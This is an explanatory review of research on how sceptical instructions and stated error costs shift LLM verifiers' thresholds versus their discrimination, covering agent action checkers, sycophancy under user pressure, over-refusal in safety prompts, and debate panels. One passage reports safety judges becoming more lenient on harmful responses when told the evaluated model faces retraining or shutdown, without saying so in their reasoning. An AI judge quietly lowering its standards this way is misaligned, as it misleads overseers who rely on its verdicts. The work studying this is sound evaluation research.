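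An instruction that only sets a critical tone has effects that are hard to predict, because it gives the verifier no new task and no rule for its verdict. Telling the verifier to presume the work is wrong amounts to claiming that the base rate of errors is high, which is roughly true only if the producer is careless. A verifier that acts on this claim may invent a fault when it cannot find one. Telling the verifier to try to refute the work changes what it does, but the instruction must also cover the case where every attempt fails. Otherwise, the verifier may treat its failure to refute the work as a reason for more suspicion.

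The burden of proof determines the verdict when evidence is missing. If the verifier cannot open a log, it refutes the claim under "reject unless supported" and confirms it under "accept unless refuted". In signal detection terms, a presumption, a burden of proof and a statement of how serious each kind of error is mainly move the threshold (c). A duty to refute and a list of faults are more likely to improve discrimination (d'), because they can lead the verifier to make observations it otherwise would not.

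Published prompts usually mix these forms. The Skeptic persona in *MAR* (Ozer, Wang and colleagues, 2025) relies on presumed error. Its prompt begins "Assume earlier reasoning may have hallucinations or leaps" and tells the model to question every assumption. In this system, four critics with different personas discuss each failed attempt at a question, and a judge turns their discussion into advice for the next attempt. On 100 difficult questions from HotPotQA, which require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the system reached 47% accuracy, compared with 44% for a single model reflecting on its own failures. This difference of three questions could easily be due to chance, and the researchers did not test the Skeptic without the other critics.

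The critics also run only after a scorer has marked an answer wrong, so the Skeptic's presumption is nearly always true. In one exception, the agent correctly named a brewery as "Stone Brewing Co", but the scorer accepted only "Stone Brewing". The agent was told that it had failed and kept searching, and on its fifth attempt it ran out of actions without giving an answer. A verifier that checks every output will see correct answers far more often than these critics did.

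### Why looking for disconfirmation can help

The case for a duty to refute draws on a 1960 experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason. He showed 29 people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to discover the rule behind them by proposing other triples. The rule was any three increasing numbers. Someone who guesses "even numbers rising by two" and tests only triples such as 8, 10, 12 will hear "yes" every time and never find out that the guess is wrong. Only six people got the rule right on their first announcement. For every triple that fitted their current guess, these six proposed 1.79 that did not, compared with 0.24 for the others.

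Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave language models a similar game. Each game started with one triple, and the model then alternately guessed the rule and proposed a new triple, for up to 45 rounds. The test set had 80 games, and each opening triple fitted at least four plausible rules. Besides the plain instructions, the researchers tried two that psychologists had developed for people. "Think in Opposites" tells the model to pick a property of its last triple and reverse it. "Dual-Goal" asks for two rules, one for triples called DAX and one for all the rest, called MED, so a triple that doesn't fit the DAX rule counts as an example of MED rather than as a wrong answer.

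The study's eleven models include the Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, counted separately. These average success rates are calculated from the study's results for each model.

| Models | Plain instructions | Think in Opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six that reason before answering | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five that answer directly | 19% | 25% | 13% |

The paper's headline improvement, from 42% to 56%, therefore describes only the reasoning models. Dual-Goal made the non-reasoning models worse on average, perhaps because keeping track of two rules is hard without extended reasoning. Among the reasoning models, Qwen3-32B gained the most from Think in Opposites. Its success rate rose from 41% to 61%, and the share of its triples that contradicted its current guess rose from about one in eight to one in three.

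A model can also become more successful without proposing more disconfirming tests. Turning on reasoning in Qwen3-32B, with plain instructions, raised its success rate from 33% to 41% even though it proposed fewer contradicting triples.

*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) replaced the numbers with categories. A model saw three items, such as a pocketed bat, a skimmer and a tarsier, and had up to 20 turns to find the hidden category, in this case "animal". Each of 12 models played 100 games. The items always came from a narrower category than the hidden one, such as vertebrates, so a model that tested only more vertebrates could not discover that the hidden category was broader.

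GPT-5.2-Chat won 75% of its games and expected 27% of its tests to confirm its guess. For the models without extended reasoning, that share was between 66% and 82%, and the best of them, DeepSeek-V3.1, won 41% of its games. Across the 12 models, the share of confirming tests correlated with the success rate at −0.78 (rank correlation). The relationship also held between games after the researchers controlled for differences between models. This evidence is correlational, since nobody instructed the models to test differently, and a model may propose better tests because it already understands the game better.

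The games' design also favours tests outside the current guess. Bertolazzi and colleagues acknowledge this, citing Klayman and Ha's 1987 work, which showed that the best test depends on how a guess is wrong. An example inside the guess can refute it if it is too broad, but only an example outside it can show that it is too narrow.

Many of the claims that a verifier checks are too broad. "Customers no longer pay twice" covers every payment, so one double charge is enough to refute it. Pressing the button twice quickly tests a case that the claim covers. The advice from the games to choose a test that would come out differently if the claim were false still applies. A single slow click is a poor test because it would probably produce one charge with or without the fix.

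### Listing suspicions before testing them

Two recent methods test this choice on agents that act on a user's behalf. Both check each action that would change something, such as sending a payment, before it takes effect. Their main benchmark is AppWorld, a set of nine simulated everyday applications, where a single wrong change can spoil a task.

*ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) has a second agent pause the main agent's action and look for evidence to support it. The second agent checks that the action's details match the environment, that it refers to the right people or objects, and that it respects the user's constraints. It can reread earlier results or make read-only queries. If it rejects the action, it returns the conflicting evidence without its own opinions, and the main agent tries again. With GPT-5-mini, the completion rate on AppWorld's harder tasks rose from 42.0%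 to 62.6%. Self-Refine, an older method in which the model critiques and revises its own output, lowered the completion rate on the ordinary tasks from 63.7% to 60.1%.

A wrong action can pass every check for support, as Oh, Heo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents*. Asked to split a dinner bill among those who attended, an agent may confirm the amount and the guest list on the invitation, yet miss a message in which one guest cancelled. Their method, BLACKSWAN, asks how the action could be wrong. The same model proposes the action and checks it, in four steps:

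1. **Expect.** The model predicts what the action itself will achieve, before it gathers any new evidence. For the dinner, it might predict that everyone who attended will receive a request for an equal share.
2. **Suspect.** It lists up to five specific ways in which the prediction could fail. The prompt names five kinds of fault to consider: the wrong object, an incomplete set, a wrong value or operation, something already present in the environment, and a part of the user's wording that the action ignores. Each suspicion must point to the part of the code it would affect. The model may return an empty list, in which case the action runs at once.
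3. **Test.** It marks each suspicion as confirmed, dismissed or deferred, using earlier observations or up to 50 new read-only queries. The prompt tells it neither to defend the action nor to assume that a suspicion is true, and rules out plausibility as evidence.
4. **Decide.** One confirmed suspicion blocks the action, and the model drafts a replacement with the evidence in view. Dismissed and deferred suspicions do not block it. After three redrafts, the last version runs even if a suspicion still stands.

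When the agent is about to declare the task finished, the model instead uses the second step to go through the user's words and list anything that may remain undone, because a check on proposed actions cannot catch an action that nobody proposed.

The list of doubts comes before the tests because, in earlier work cited by Oh and colleagues, models that raised and checked doubts in one pass tended to raise ones that looked easy to settle. Writing the list first also means the model must give a verdict on every doubt, so it cannot drop the one about the cancelled guest once the guest list looks right.

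BLACKSWAN completed 84.7% of AppWorld's harder tasks with Qwen3.5-27B reasoning before each step. The same agent without any checks completed 58.4%, and the researchers' own version of ACCORD completed 63.5%. They rebuilt ACCORD from its description because no code was available, and ACCORD's creators reported 69.8% with the same model.

The researchers varied two choices separately to find out which part of the method mattered, with the model's reasoning switched off. The verifier looked either for ways the action could be wrong or for conditions the action had to meet to be right. It either wrote these down before testing or formed them silently as it went.

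| Tasks completed | Written down first | Formed during testing |
|---|---|---|
| How could the action be wrong? | 81.6% | 72.7% |
| What must hold for it to be right? | 76.0% | 72.6% |

Asking for refutation made no difference when the model did not write down its suspicions, but added 5.6 percentage points when it listed them in writing. The researchers conclude that the two choices work only in combination, so copying only the words "try to refute this" from the method would probably help little. Writing a list may help a little on its own, since it added 3.4 points even when the model looked for support. That smaller gain could be noise, because repeated runs of BLACKSWAN with reasoning off had a standard deviation of 2.9 points in the main experiment.

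The experiment measured task completion, so both of the verifier's error rates are unknown. A task can succeed because the verifier caught a wrong action, or because the agent redrafted successfully after a mistaken refutation. The closest available measure is the verifier's verdict on the final action, in which the agent declares the task finished. BLACKSWAN rejected that action in 20.7% of failed tasks and 2.9% of successful ones, while ACCORD rejected it in 1.8% of failed tasks and 4.1% of successful ones. BLACKSWAN's verdicts matched the outcome better, but it still accepted the final action in about four out of five failed tasks. These percentages are not error rates, because a task counts as a success when the verifier catches an omission and the agent then repairs it.

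Across all its checks, BLACKSWAN rejected 54.4% of proposed actions, compared with 8.4% for ACCORD. A mistaken rejection usually leads only to another draft, so the high rate is less worrying than it would be in a system that discards whatever the verifier rejects. The extra drafts and queries still add expense. On three of the four models in the cost comparison, BLACKSWAN cost between 1.5 and 9.4 times as much as the unchecked agent and completed 1.39 to 2.25 times as many tasks.

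Oh and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the burden of proof. They quote the instruction "default to APPROVE" from ACCORD's checker prompt, whereas BLACKSWAN is meant to hold an action back until it is justified. Yet BLACKSWAN's decision rule also lets an action run unless evidence confirms a suspicion. The methods differ more clearly in how far they searched. In 53.1% of ACCORD's failures, the checker never looked in the application where the fault lay, compared with 11.3% for BLACKSWAN. A designer can therefore tell a checker to search aggressively and still require evidence for any refutation.

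### When presumed error decides the verdict

In *Cognitive Inception*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to judge whether images and videos were real or AI-generated. Their sceptical prompt told the model to treat whatever it saw as a deceptive fake, whether or not it was one. This applied a presumption of error to both the search for flaws and the verdict.

With the sceptical prompt, the model mentioned more visual details in AI-generated videos than with a neutral prompt, and more of them matched the reference explanations of what gave the videos away. However, its verdicts became useless because it called almost everything a fake. The researchers therefore added a second sceptic, which reads each objection without seeing the picture and treats it as invalid until proven. It can also suspend judgement and send the first sceptic back to look for a missing detail. With GPT-4o,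 the system called the picture a fake if at least one objection survived.

In the table, the claim is "this is real". Each cell gives the false confirmation rate (the share of fakes accepted as real), followed by the false refutation rate (the share of real items called fake).

| Set-up | AEGIS videos | Forensics-Bench videos | Forensics-Bench images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sceptic | 81% / 1% | 45% / 5% | 44% / 2% |
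| Picture sceptic only | 0% / 99% | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% |
| Objection sceptic only | 88% / 1% | 60% / 0% | 33% / 34% |
| Both sceptics | 44% / 8% | 16% / 8% | 14% / 49% |

The collapse does not show up in the accuracy scores. The picture sceptic alone scored 70% on the images, slightly above the neutral model's 69%, because about 70% of the images were fakes.

Adding the second sceptic restored a usable verdict, but the results were mixed. Calculated from the rates in the table, d' rose from 1.77 to 2.40 on the Forensics-Bench videos. It also rose from 1.45 to 1.56 on AEGIS, but rounding could explain that difference. On the images it fell from 2.20 to 1.11, and the full system called about half of the real images fake, even though its accuracy rose to 76%. These tests used GPT-4o, from 2024, to judge the pictures and OpenAI's o3-mini, from 2025, to judge the objections. Newer models might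 be less affected by the presumption, but the results are still a good reason to test a sceptical prompt on plenty of correct outputs before using it.

### Setting the threshold from costs

How suspicious a verifier should be before it refutes a claim depends on what each mistake costs. Let q be the probability that the claim is wrong, given everything the verifier has seen. Let C_fc be the cost of a false confirmation and C_fr the cost of a false refutation, and suppose that correct verdicts cost nothing. Then

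expected cost of confirming = q × C_fc

expected cost of refuting = (1 − q) × C_fr

Refuting is the cheaper choice when (1 − q) × C_fr is less than q × C_fc, which rearranges to

q > C_fr / (C_fr + C_fc)

If false confirmations and false refutations are equally harmful, the verifier should refute any claim that is more likely wrong than right, so the cut-off is a 0.5 probability that the claim is wrong. If a false confirmation is nine times as harmful, the cut-off falls to 0.1, and a 10% chance that customers still pay twice is enough to hold back the fix. If a false refutation is twice as harmful as a false confirmation, the cut-off rises to 0.67. That might suit a screen for incoming bug reports, where a refuted report is lost but a later check catches most of the false reports that get through.

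A verifier that can abstain needs two cut-offs. If sending a claim to a person costs C_a, the verifier should confirm when q is below C_a / C_fc, refute when q is above 1 − C_a / C_fr, and abstain in between. Suppose a false refutation (C_fr) costs 1, a false confirmation (C_fc) 9 and a human review (C_a) 0.5. The verifier should confirm when q is below about 0.06 and refute when it is above 0.5. If a review costs more than 0.9 in this example, abstaining never has the lowest expected cost.

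The rule also translates into a value of c. With a base rate p and equal spreads of suspicion, the best threshold is

c = ln[(C_fr / C_fc) × (1 − p) / p] / d'

This makes it possible to work out how much worse a verifier in effect treats one kind of error than the other. In the earlier invented example, with a base rate of 30%, the neutral verifier's threshold would be right if a false refutation were about 1.6 times as bad as a false confirmation. The sceptical verifier's threshold would be right if a false confirmation were about 1.9 times as bad as a false refutation.

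If a false confirmation were nine times as harmful, the sceptical verifier should lower its c from 0.16 to about −0.99. It would then refute 95% of the false claims and 62% of the true ones. With such modest discrimination, high stakes justify rejecting most true claims. A designer who finds that unacceptable needs a verifier with a higher d' or an inexpensive second review, because a stronger prompt cannot remove the trade-off.

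A model may still fail to weigh these harms when they are included in its prompt. The rule requires a probability, but a model can write "refuted" without estimating one. Its estimate may be poor if it has no information about how often the producer is wrong. It may also treat "nine times as much harm" as a general call for caution and respond the same way to "three times".

Stating the costs of the errors will probably shift the threshold somewhat, since much smaller changes do. *Represented but misread* found that reordering the answer options also shifts it. For a verifier with the invented sceptic's d', the average shift is equivalent to nearly tripling the relative cost of one error, so the order of the options could cancel much of the effect of a chosen cost ratio.

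It is more dependable to have the verifier give the probability that a claim is wrong and let ordinary code apply the cut-off. The designer then checks these probabilities against claims whose truth is known. If a quarter of the claims rated at 10% turn out to be wrong, the code should use a lower cut-off or correct the figure first. If the verifier only ever answers 5% or 90%, every cut-off between those values has the same effect, so the code cannot precisely weigh false confirmations against false refutations. Designers who prefer to state these weights in the prompt can at least run the same claims with several ratios and check whether the share of refutations changes as the rule predicts.

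### Costs as a training reward

The same penalties can be used as a reward signal in training. With the figures above, a verifier would lose 9 points for each false confirmation, 1 for each false refutation and half a point for each abstention. A model that maximised its average reward would learn to apply the cut-offs without having them in its instruction. What it learned would also depend on the share of wrong outputs in its training data. A verifier trained on sets where half of the outputs are wrong will refute too readily when it checks a producer that is wrong 5% of the time.

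McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, used human feedback to train models at OpenAI to write critiques that point out problems in code. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, and the models caught more bugs than paid human reviewers. The models also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the models caught about as many bugs as the models alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. Because the models wrote critiques for people to judge, these results do not show how well a trained model would decide on its own what to reject.

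Later work has trained the verifier together with the solver. In *Dr. MAS*, Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained both with a single reward based on whether the whole task succeeded. The verifier either accepts a solution or asks for another round. A false refutation lowers the reward only if the solver then replaces a correct answer with a wrong one, so the verifier gets no direct signal about its rates of false confirmation and false refutation.

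In a related question-answering system, the verifier decided whether the agents needed to search for more evidence. When Feng and colleagues trained three separate 7-billion-parameter models with a standard method, the system learned to stop searching, and its average accuracy was 28.0%. Scaling the reward separately for each agent raised accuracy to 43.8%. The researchers attribute the failure to unstable training, but it also shows that a shared reward does not reliably keep a verifier requesting searches.

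## Whether sceptical instructions improve judgement or only produce more refutations

In studies that count both false confirmations and false refutations, sceptical instructions mostly make models refute more, whether the output is right or wrong. Some models also become better at telling right from wrong, but these improvements are smaller and less consistent. In almost all of these studies, the model could only reconsider the output without looking up anything new, so they provide little evidence about verifiers that can run tests.

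In an extreme case, GPT-4o called almost every real video a fake when acting as a sceptical judge. Most later experiments, which used milder instructions and newer models, found a smaller shift in the same direction.

### An instruction to change an answer only on evidence

*Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test on a current model. Each model answered a question, and then a simulated user, who was sometimes right, told it to change its answer. The models did not check another agent's work, but giving in to a wrong user resembles a false confirmation, and resisting a user who is right resembles a false refutation.

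The researchers took questions on law, health, business, computing, science and mathematics, and kept those that a model answered the same way every time. For each model they used up to 150 questions that it got right, where the user pushed for a wrong answer, and up to 150 that it got wrong, where the user pushed for the correct one. The user disagreed, claimed authority, repeated themselves or named a textbook, but never gave a reason.

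Three models then went through the same conversations under three system prompts. The first was plain, and the second added a short warning not to simply agree with the user. The third, the sceptical prompt, told the model to treat the user's word as a reason to re-check, and to change an answer only for an argument or fact that survived the re-check.

Llama 3.3 70B, a model from 2024, changed the most. When the user claimed authority, the sceptical prompt cut how often it gave in to a wrong user from 97% to 11%, but also cut how often it accepted a valid correction from 99% to 38%. Its d' rose by 1.21 when the user repeated the demand and by 1.01 when the user cited a textbook. Compared with the short warning, only the textbook gain remained, at 0.93. Even that gain is uncertain, because Llama gave in almost every time under the plain prompt, and d' is hard to estimate when both rates are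 close to 100%.

GPT-6 Luna already told right users from wrong ones fairly well, and the sceptical prompt made it more resistant to both. Its threshold for giving in moved by 0.82 when the user claimed authority. Its d', which measures how well it told the two apart, did not improve under any kind of pressure and fell by 0.37 when the user simply disagreed. Ministral 3 3B, a much smaller model, gave in about as often with the prompt as without it.

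The instruction helped the model that had been giving in to everyone, but made a model that had judged reasonably well more resistant to changing its answer. Two differences limit what the experiment can show about verifiers: a verifier usually has no earlier answer of its own to defend, and these models could not open the textbooks or ask a third party to get the evidence the prompt demanded.

### System prompts and the refusal of unsafe requests

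*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) varied the instruction far more widely, but on a different task. The models had to refuse unsafe requests and help with safe ones, including safe requests that sound alarming. Refusing an unsafe request counted as a hit. The results are evidence only by analogy, because deciding whether a request is dangerous differs from deciding whether a claim is true.

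The study used prompts with eight priorities, such as answering directly, refusing anything harmful, or answering only when the evidence supports it. Each priority came in a vague version, an explicit version, and an explicit version with a rule for doubtful cases. The study tested ten open-weight models on 850 requests, but GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on only 28 to 30 each, so the results are stronger evidence about the open-weight models.

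The table gives partial eta squared, the share of the variation that a factor accounts for once the other factors' shares are set aside.

| Factor | Share for discrimination (d') | Share for threshold (c) |
|---|---|---|
| Which model | 0.914 | 0.942 |
| Priority in the prompt | 0.080 | 0.286 |
| Clarity of the prompt | 0.014 (could be chance) | 0.188 |

Clearer prompts made models refuse more, with the response criterion (c) falling from 0.51 to 0.36, but left sensitivity (d') at about 2.4. Average d' was lowest with prompts for evidence, at 2.25, compared with 2.46 with prompts for direct answers.

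The shares somewhat exaggerate the contrast between d' and c. The largest gaps between two priorities were similar, at 0.25 for c and 0.21 for d', and estimates of c are less noisy because its formula halves the sampling error. Stronger evidence for the threshold effect is that all 13 models refused more readily under the refusal prompts than under the direct-answer prompts, whereas d' rose in some models and fell in others.

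The first row of the table may matter most to someone building a verifier. Discrimination varied far more between models than between prompts, so replacing a weak verifier with a better model is likely to help more than rewriting its instructions.

### A sceptic on a panel

Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, gave one member of a three-agent panel the sceptical role. The agents, all copies of GPT-5.5 Chat, read a claim and a passage of evidence and decided whether the passage supported the claim. The sceptic looked for contradictions and missing support. An advocate accepted paraphrase and direct inference, and rejected claims mainly for clear contradictions. A domain expert checked that the evidence covered every part of the claim. Each agent first judged alone, then read the others' arguments and could change its verdict. Two matching votes decided the panel's verdict, so the sceptic's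 veto applied only when there was no majority.

Ji tested the panel on 1,950 examples from six sets, each half supported and half unsupported, and compared it with a single GPT-5 mini. The d' and c values below are calculated from the published accuracies and acceptance rates, counting abstentions as wrong verdicts. Each cell shows GPT-5 mini first and the panel second.

| Test set | Unsupported claims rejected | Supported claims accepted | d' | c |
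|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 44% → 55% | 84% → 77% | 0.83 → 0.85 | 0.57 → 0.31 |
| VitaminC | 95% → 94% | 58% → 76% | 1.88 → 2.29 | −0.73 → −0.43 |
| HaluEval | 81% → 79% | 84% → 87% | 1.87 → 1.92 | 0.07 → 0.14 |
| WiCE | 78% → 82% | 88% → 80% | 1.93 → 1.75 | 0.19 → −0.05 |
| SciFact | 93% → 91% | 70% → 63% | 1.97 → 1.66 | −0.46 → −0.50 |

On RAGTruth, which tests whether answers stay faithful to retrieved documents, the panel rejected more supported and unsupported answers alike and was no better at telling them apart. On VitaminC, a set of Wikipedia claims with subtle edits, the panel accepted many more supported claims and still rejected almost as many unsupported ones, so its discrimination (d') improved. Each example in the sixth set joined four claims, all of which had to be supported. The panel accepted only 3.8% of the fully supported examples, and its accuracy of 50.5% was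 no better than chance.

These comparisons do not isolate the effect of debate, because the panel and the single judge used different models. The improvement on VitaminC may only mean that GPT-5.5 Chat is better than GPT-5 mini at this task. When Ji used a reasoning model as the single judge on three of the sets, the panel did slightly worse than that judge on all three.

Comparisons within the panel avoid this problem and suggest that the discussion added little. Ji measured how much each second-round argument differed in meaning from what the agents had already written, and the median was 0.068 on a scale where zero means nothing new. Panels also leaned towards rejection when the sceptic spoke first and towards acceptance when the advocate did. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, accuracy differed by eight percentage points between the best and worst speaking orders.

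The roles did not produce three independent opinions either. Ji calculated the correlation between the agents' errors, where 1 means that two agents are always wrong on the same items and 0 means that their errors are unrelated. For the advocate and the domain expert, it was between 0.67 and 0.93 on every set. The sceptic differed more from the advocate, with a correlation of 0.29 on WiCE and 0.38 on SciFact, though the correlation reached 0.98 on the four-claim examples. A sceptical role can therefore change which items a model gets wrong without necessarily reducing the number of errors. When the other two agents agreed on a mistake, they outvoted the sceptic.

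Ji then tested whether better wording would help by having a model study the panel's failures and rewrite the role prompts. The best version, which rewrote the sceptic's prompt, raised accuracy on 120 new examples from 53.3% to 59.2%, with seven more correct verdicts and no new errors. The original panel had abstained in all seven cases. The sceptic's new instructions were to treat missing support as grounds for rejection instead of abstention. They also ruled out rejecting valid paraphrases and inferences, so part of the improvement may have come from less scepticism.

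The gain is uncertain. Ji tried seven alternative versions, and the best of seven will often look good by luck. The p-value is 0.016 before correcting for this and about 0.11 after. Repeated runs of the original prompts also differed by about 3.3 points. A second set of 120 examples showed a gain of 5 points, which is encouraging but open to similar doubts.

The original panel and all seven alternatives misjudged another 49 of the 120 examples. In 40 of these, the evidence supported the claim but the panel rejected it. The panel's main fault was rejecting too many claims, and no version of the prompts fixed this.

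### Verifiers that retreat into "uncertain"

*Propose, Critique, Falsify*, a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tests whether pipelines of agents that criticise scientific claims and try to falsify them lower the false discovery rate, which is the share of confirmed claims that are false. It covers biomedical claims, simulated statistical experiments and judgements of whether an idea is new.

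The pipelines led models to miss many more true claims. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o became over-cautious, and models often answered "uncertain" instead of giving a verdict that might be wrong. The false discovery rate, the share of confirmed claims that are false, was undefined in many conditions because the verifier confirmed nothing. GPT-5.4 instead called nearly every claim valid, and its false discovery rate was 0.75. Repeated self-refinement raised the false discovery rate in every model tested.

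If a verifier confirms every claim, its false discovery rate equals the proportion of claims that are false. GPT-5.4 confirmed nearly every claim, so its rate of 0.75 probably means that about three quarters of the claims in that condition were false. The rate is therefore a poor measure of GPT-5.4's ability to recognise a false claim.

The same kind of pipeline made two models too cautious and a third too lenient, so a designer who upgrades the model behind a verifier cannot assume that the old prompt will have the same effect. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4 from 2025, and their successors may be less likely to fall back on "uncertain".

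### Accounts of the producer's reasoning

Text that isn't meant as an instruction can also change how readily a verifier refutes a claim. The restaurant auditors studied by Chen and colleagues caught nearly every error however the assistant described its own checks, but each of the three steps towards a more detailed description multiplied the odds of a false refutation by 1.44 (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 1.63). One such step would raise a false refutation rate of 39% to about 48%.

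Length does not explain the whole effect, since the longest account produced no more false refutations than the second longest. The auditors' stated reasons are more helpful. When the customer reviews had no labels, the auditors explained about 60% of their mistaken rejections by saying they could not tell which restaurant a review described. Adding labels eliminated that reason and reduced mistaken rejections from 592 to 342.

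But the auditors more often gave another reason for rejecting a recommendation, which was that no review positively confirmed a criterion. This treats "not proven" as "wrong". The published percentages imply that such rejections rose from about 60 to about 170 once the reviews had labels. Some auditors may have been inclined to reject anyway and given the next available reason, so the stated reasons are an imperfect guide to why they rejected.

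Qwen3-next-80b, the worst-affected auditor, had almost the same average confidence when it wrongly rejected a recommendation (94.4 out of 100) as when it rightly accepted one (94.9). Gemma 3 27B's averages were further apart, at 75.6 for wrong rejections and 91.3 for correct acceptances. A system could send Gemma's low-confidence rejections to a person, but the same filter would not help catch Qwen's wrong rejections.

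*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that explanations pushed judges the opposite way. Fourteen models judged proposed answers to 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to mislead models. The researchers kept the answers the same and added different explanations, each of which supported the answer whether or not it was right.

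| Explanation | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 70.3% | 12.6% |
| Reasoning produced together with the answer | 71.4% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 70.1% | 12.6% |

On average, the explanations raised c by about 0.4, a shift towards acceptance. The change in d' was at most 0.09 and could be due to chance. Accuracy fell by less than two points because the correct answers that judges newly accepted nearly offset the wrong ones. An ordinary justification had as much effect as a deliberately persuasive argument.

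The effect was largest in open-weight models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. Two newer proprietary models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected slightly more wrong answers when the answers came with explanations. But on a second set of questions, explanations misled Luna too.

A detailed account made the auditors harsher but the picture judges more lenient. Chen and colleagues told their auditors that the assistant was sometimes wrong, and a longer account gave them more claims to confirm. The picture judges had a harder task. Their average rates without explanations correspond to a d' of only about 0.5, so they may have relied on the text because they could not read the image well. Poor image reading cannot be the full explanation, because persuasive arguments also lowered the rejection of wrong answers from 84% to 77% on an easy set, where the judges answered 93% of questions correctly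 themselves.

In the same study's small test of a sceptical instruction, ten of the judges read persuasive explanations after being told to decide conservatively. This raised their rejection of wrong answers by 25% compared with explanations alone. Answering the question before judging raised it by 13%. Acceptance of correct answers was 11% and 12% higher, respectively, than with no explanation.

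Because those two comparisons use different starting points, they do not directly show how much the conservative instruction reduced acceptance of correct answers. A rough estimate, which assumes that the ten judges resembled the full group of fourteen, is that the instruction raised the rejection of wrong answers from about 30% to 37% and lowered the acceptance of correct ones from about 87% to 85%. That would be a small improvement in d', from about 0.6 to 0.7. The effect varied between models. Cai and colleagues report that the instruction raised Gemma 3 12B's rejection of wrong answers by 22.7 percentage points and lowered InternVL3.5-8B's by one point.

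### A sentence about consequences

In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) added a note to the judge's prompt about what would happen to the model under evaluation. The note said either that models with low scores would be retrained, that they would be shut down, or that models with high safety scores would reach millions of users. Three judges labelled 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe, with and without each version of the note.

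These results are for the retraining note on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The "subtly harmful" responses were the hardest to classify because they presented dangerous details as general information. Arrows run from the neutral prompt to the prompt with the note, and d' and c are calculated from the published rates.

| Judge | Subtly harmful responses flagged | Safe responses flagged | d' | c |
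|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.7% → 32.7% | 10.0% → 7.3% | 0.99 → 1.01 | 0.78 → 0.95 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 33.1% → 26.0% | 9.4% → 6.0% | 0.88 → 0.91 | 0.88 → 1.10 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.7% → 32.7% | 14.0% → 12.0% | 0.79 → 0.73 | 0.68 → 0.81 |

All three judges became more lenient towards both harmful and safe responses. Flagging fell most with the note about millions of users, which the researchers had expected to make judges stricter. With that note, DeepSeek-R1 flagged 23.3% of the subtly harmful responses, down from 33.1%.

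The effect is less uniform than these figures suggest. The published tables contain 72 comparisons across HarmBench and WildGuard, a second set of safety tests. The share of flagged responses fell in 46 of them, rose in 16 and stayed the same in 10. Most of the exceptions came from WildGuard. The three judges date from 2024 and early 2025, and the study included no proprietary frontier models.

A keyword search of DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning found no mention of the consequences in any of 4,560 judgements. Such a search can miss paraphrases, but the result suggests that a verifier's explanation may not reveal what influenced its verdict. Stating the consequences of errors in a verifier's prompt may also affect its verdict. For example, telling it that a rejection will set the producer back by a day may make it more lenient, even if the designer meant only to inform it.

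### When scepticism brings new evidence

There is a strong case that sceptical instructions mainly move the decision threshold of a verifier that judges from a fixed text. The pattern appears in three quite different tasks: responding to users, refusing requests and checking claims against a passage. Some of the newest models show it too. Designers can use a sceptical prompt to adjust that threshold, but the prompt is unlikely to improve the verifier's judgement.

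These studies could hardly have found much else, though, because when the evidence is fixed, a sceptical instruction can help only by making the model notice something it had overlooked. Ji's agents all read the same passage, the models that Basta and colleagues tested could not check a citation, and the auditors and picture judges started with all the evidence they would get.

The case for treating scepticism as a search is that a verifier can gather new evidence. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026), a position paper, proposes that agents who analyse scientific data should also run the checks most likely to break their own conclusions. If a drug seems to work, for example, the critic could test whether the patients who took it were healthier to begin with. *Beyond Self-Critique* (2026) argues that a model reviewing its own claim may repeat it without any independent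 evidence, and dismisses debate between copies of one model as "self-critique with theatrics". These arguments do not measure whether sceptical instructions improve judgement.

Some results support the idea that better evidence improves discrimination. When the restaurant auditors read the most elaborate account, labels on the reviews reduced Qwen3-next-80b's false refutations from 96% to 65% and Gemma's from 58% to 30%, while both models still caught nearly every error. The published values imply that d' rose from about 0.7 to 2.0 for Qwen and from 2.2 to 2.9 for Gemma, although the exact values are uncertain because so few errors got through. The improvement is still real, since false refutations fell with no loss of detection. No instruction in these studies achieved an improvement as large without also losing many correct outputs.

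BLACKSWAN, which tests its listed suspicions with new queries, is the most promising example of a sceptical search, but its error rates are unknown.

A model looking for a fault in a solution can also miss it, even when it could probably solve the problem itself. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha et al., 2025) collected wrong solutions to programming problems, each with a counterexample found by human experts (an input that makes the program fail). OpenAI's o3-mini, at its highest reasoning setting and able to run code, found a counterexample for fewer than 9% of these solutions, although its ratings suggested that it could solve up to 48% of the problems from scratch.

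How much a search helps depends on how often it finds real faults and how often it reports false ones. Take the invented neutral verifier again, which refutes 25% of false claims and 4% of true ones. Suppose it now also looks for a counterexample, refutes the claim if it finds one, and otherwise judges as before. Let s be the share of false claims for which it finds a real counterexample, and e the share of true claims for which it mistakes something harmless for a counterexample. If the outcome of the search does not depend on how suspicious the verifier already was, then

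new H = s + (1 − s)H

new F = e + (1 − e)F

| Real counterexamples found (s) | Mistaken counterexamples (e) | False claims refuted | True claims refuted | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | No search | 25% | 4% | 1.08 |
| 9% | 0% | 32% | 4% | 1.28 |
| 50% | 0% | 62.5% | 4% | 2.07 |
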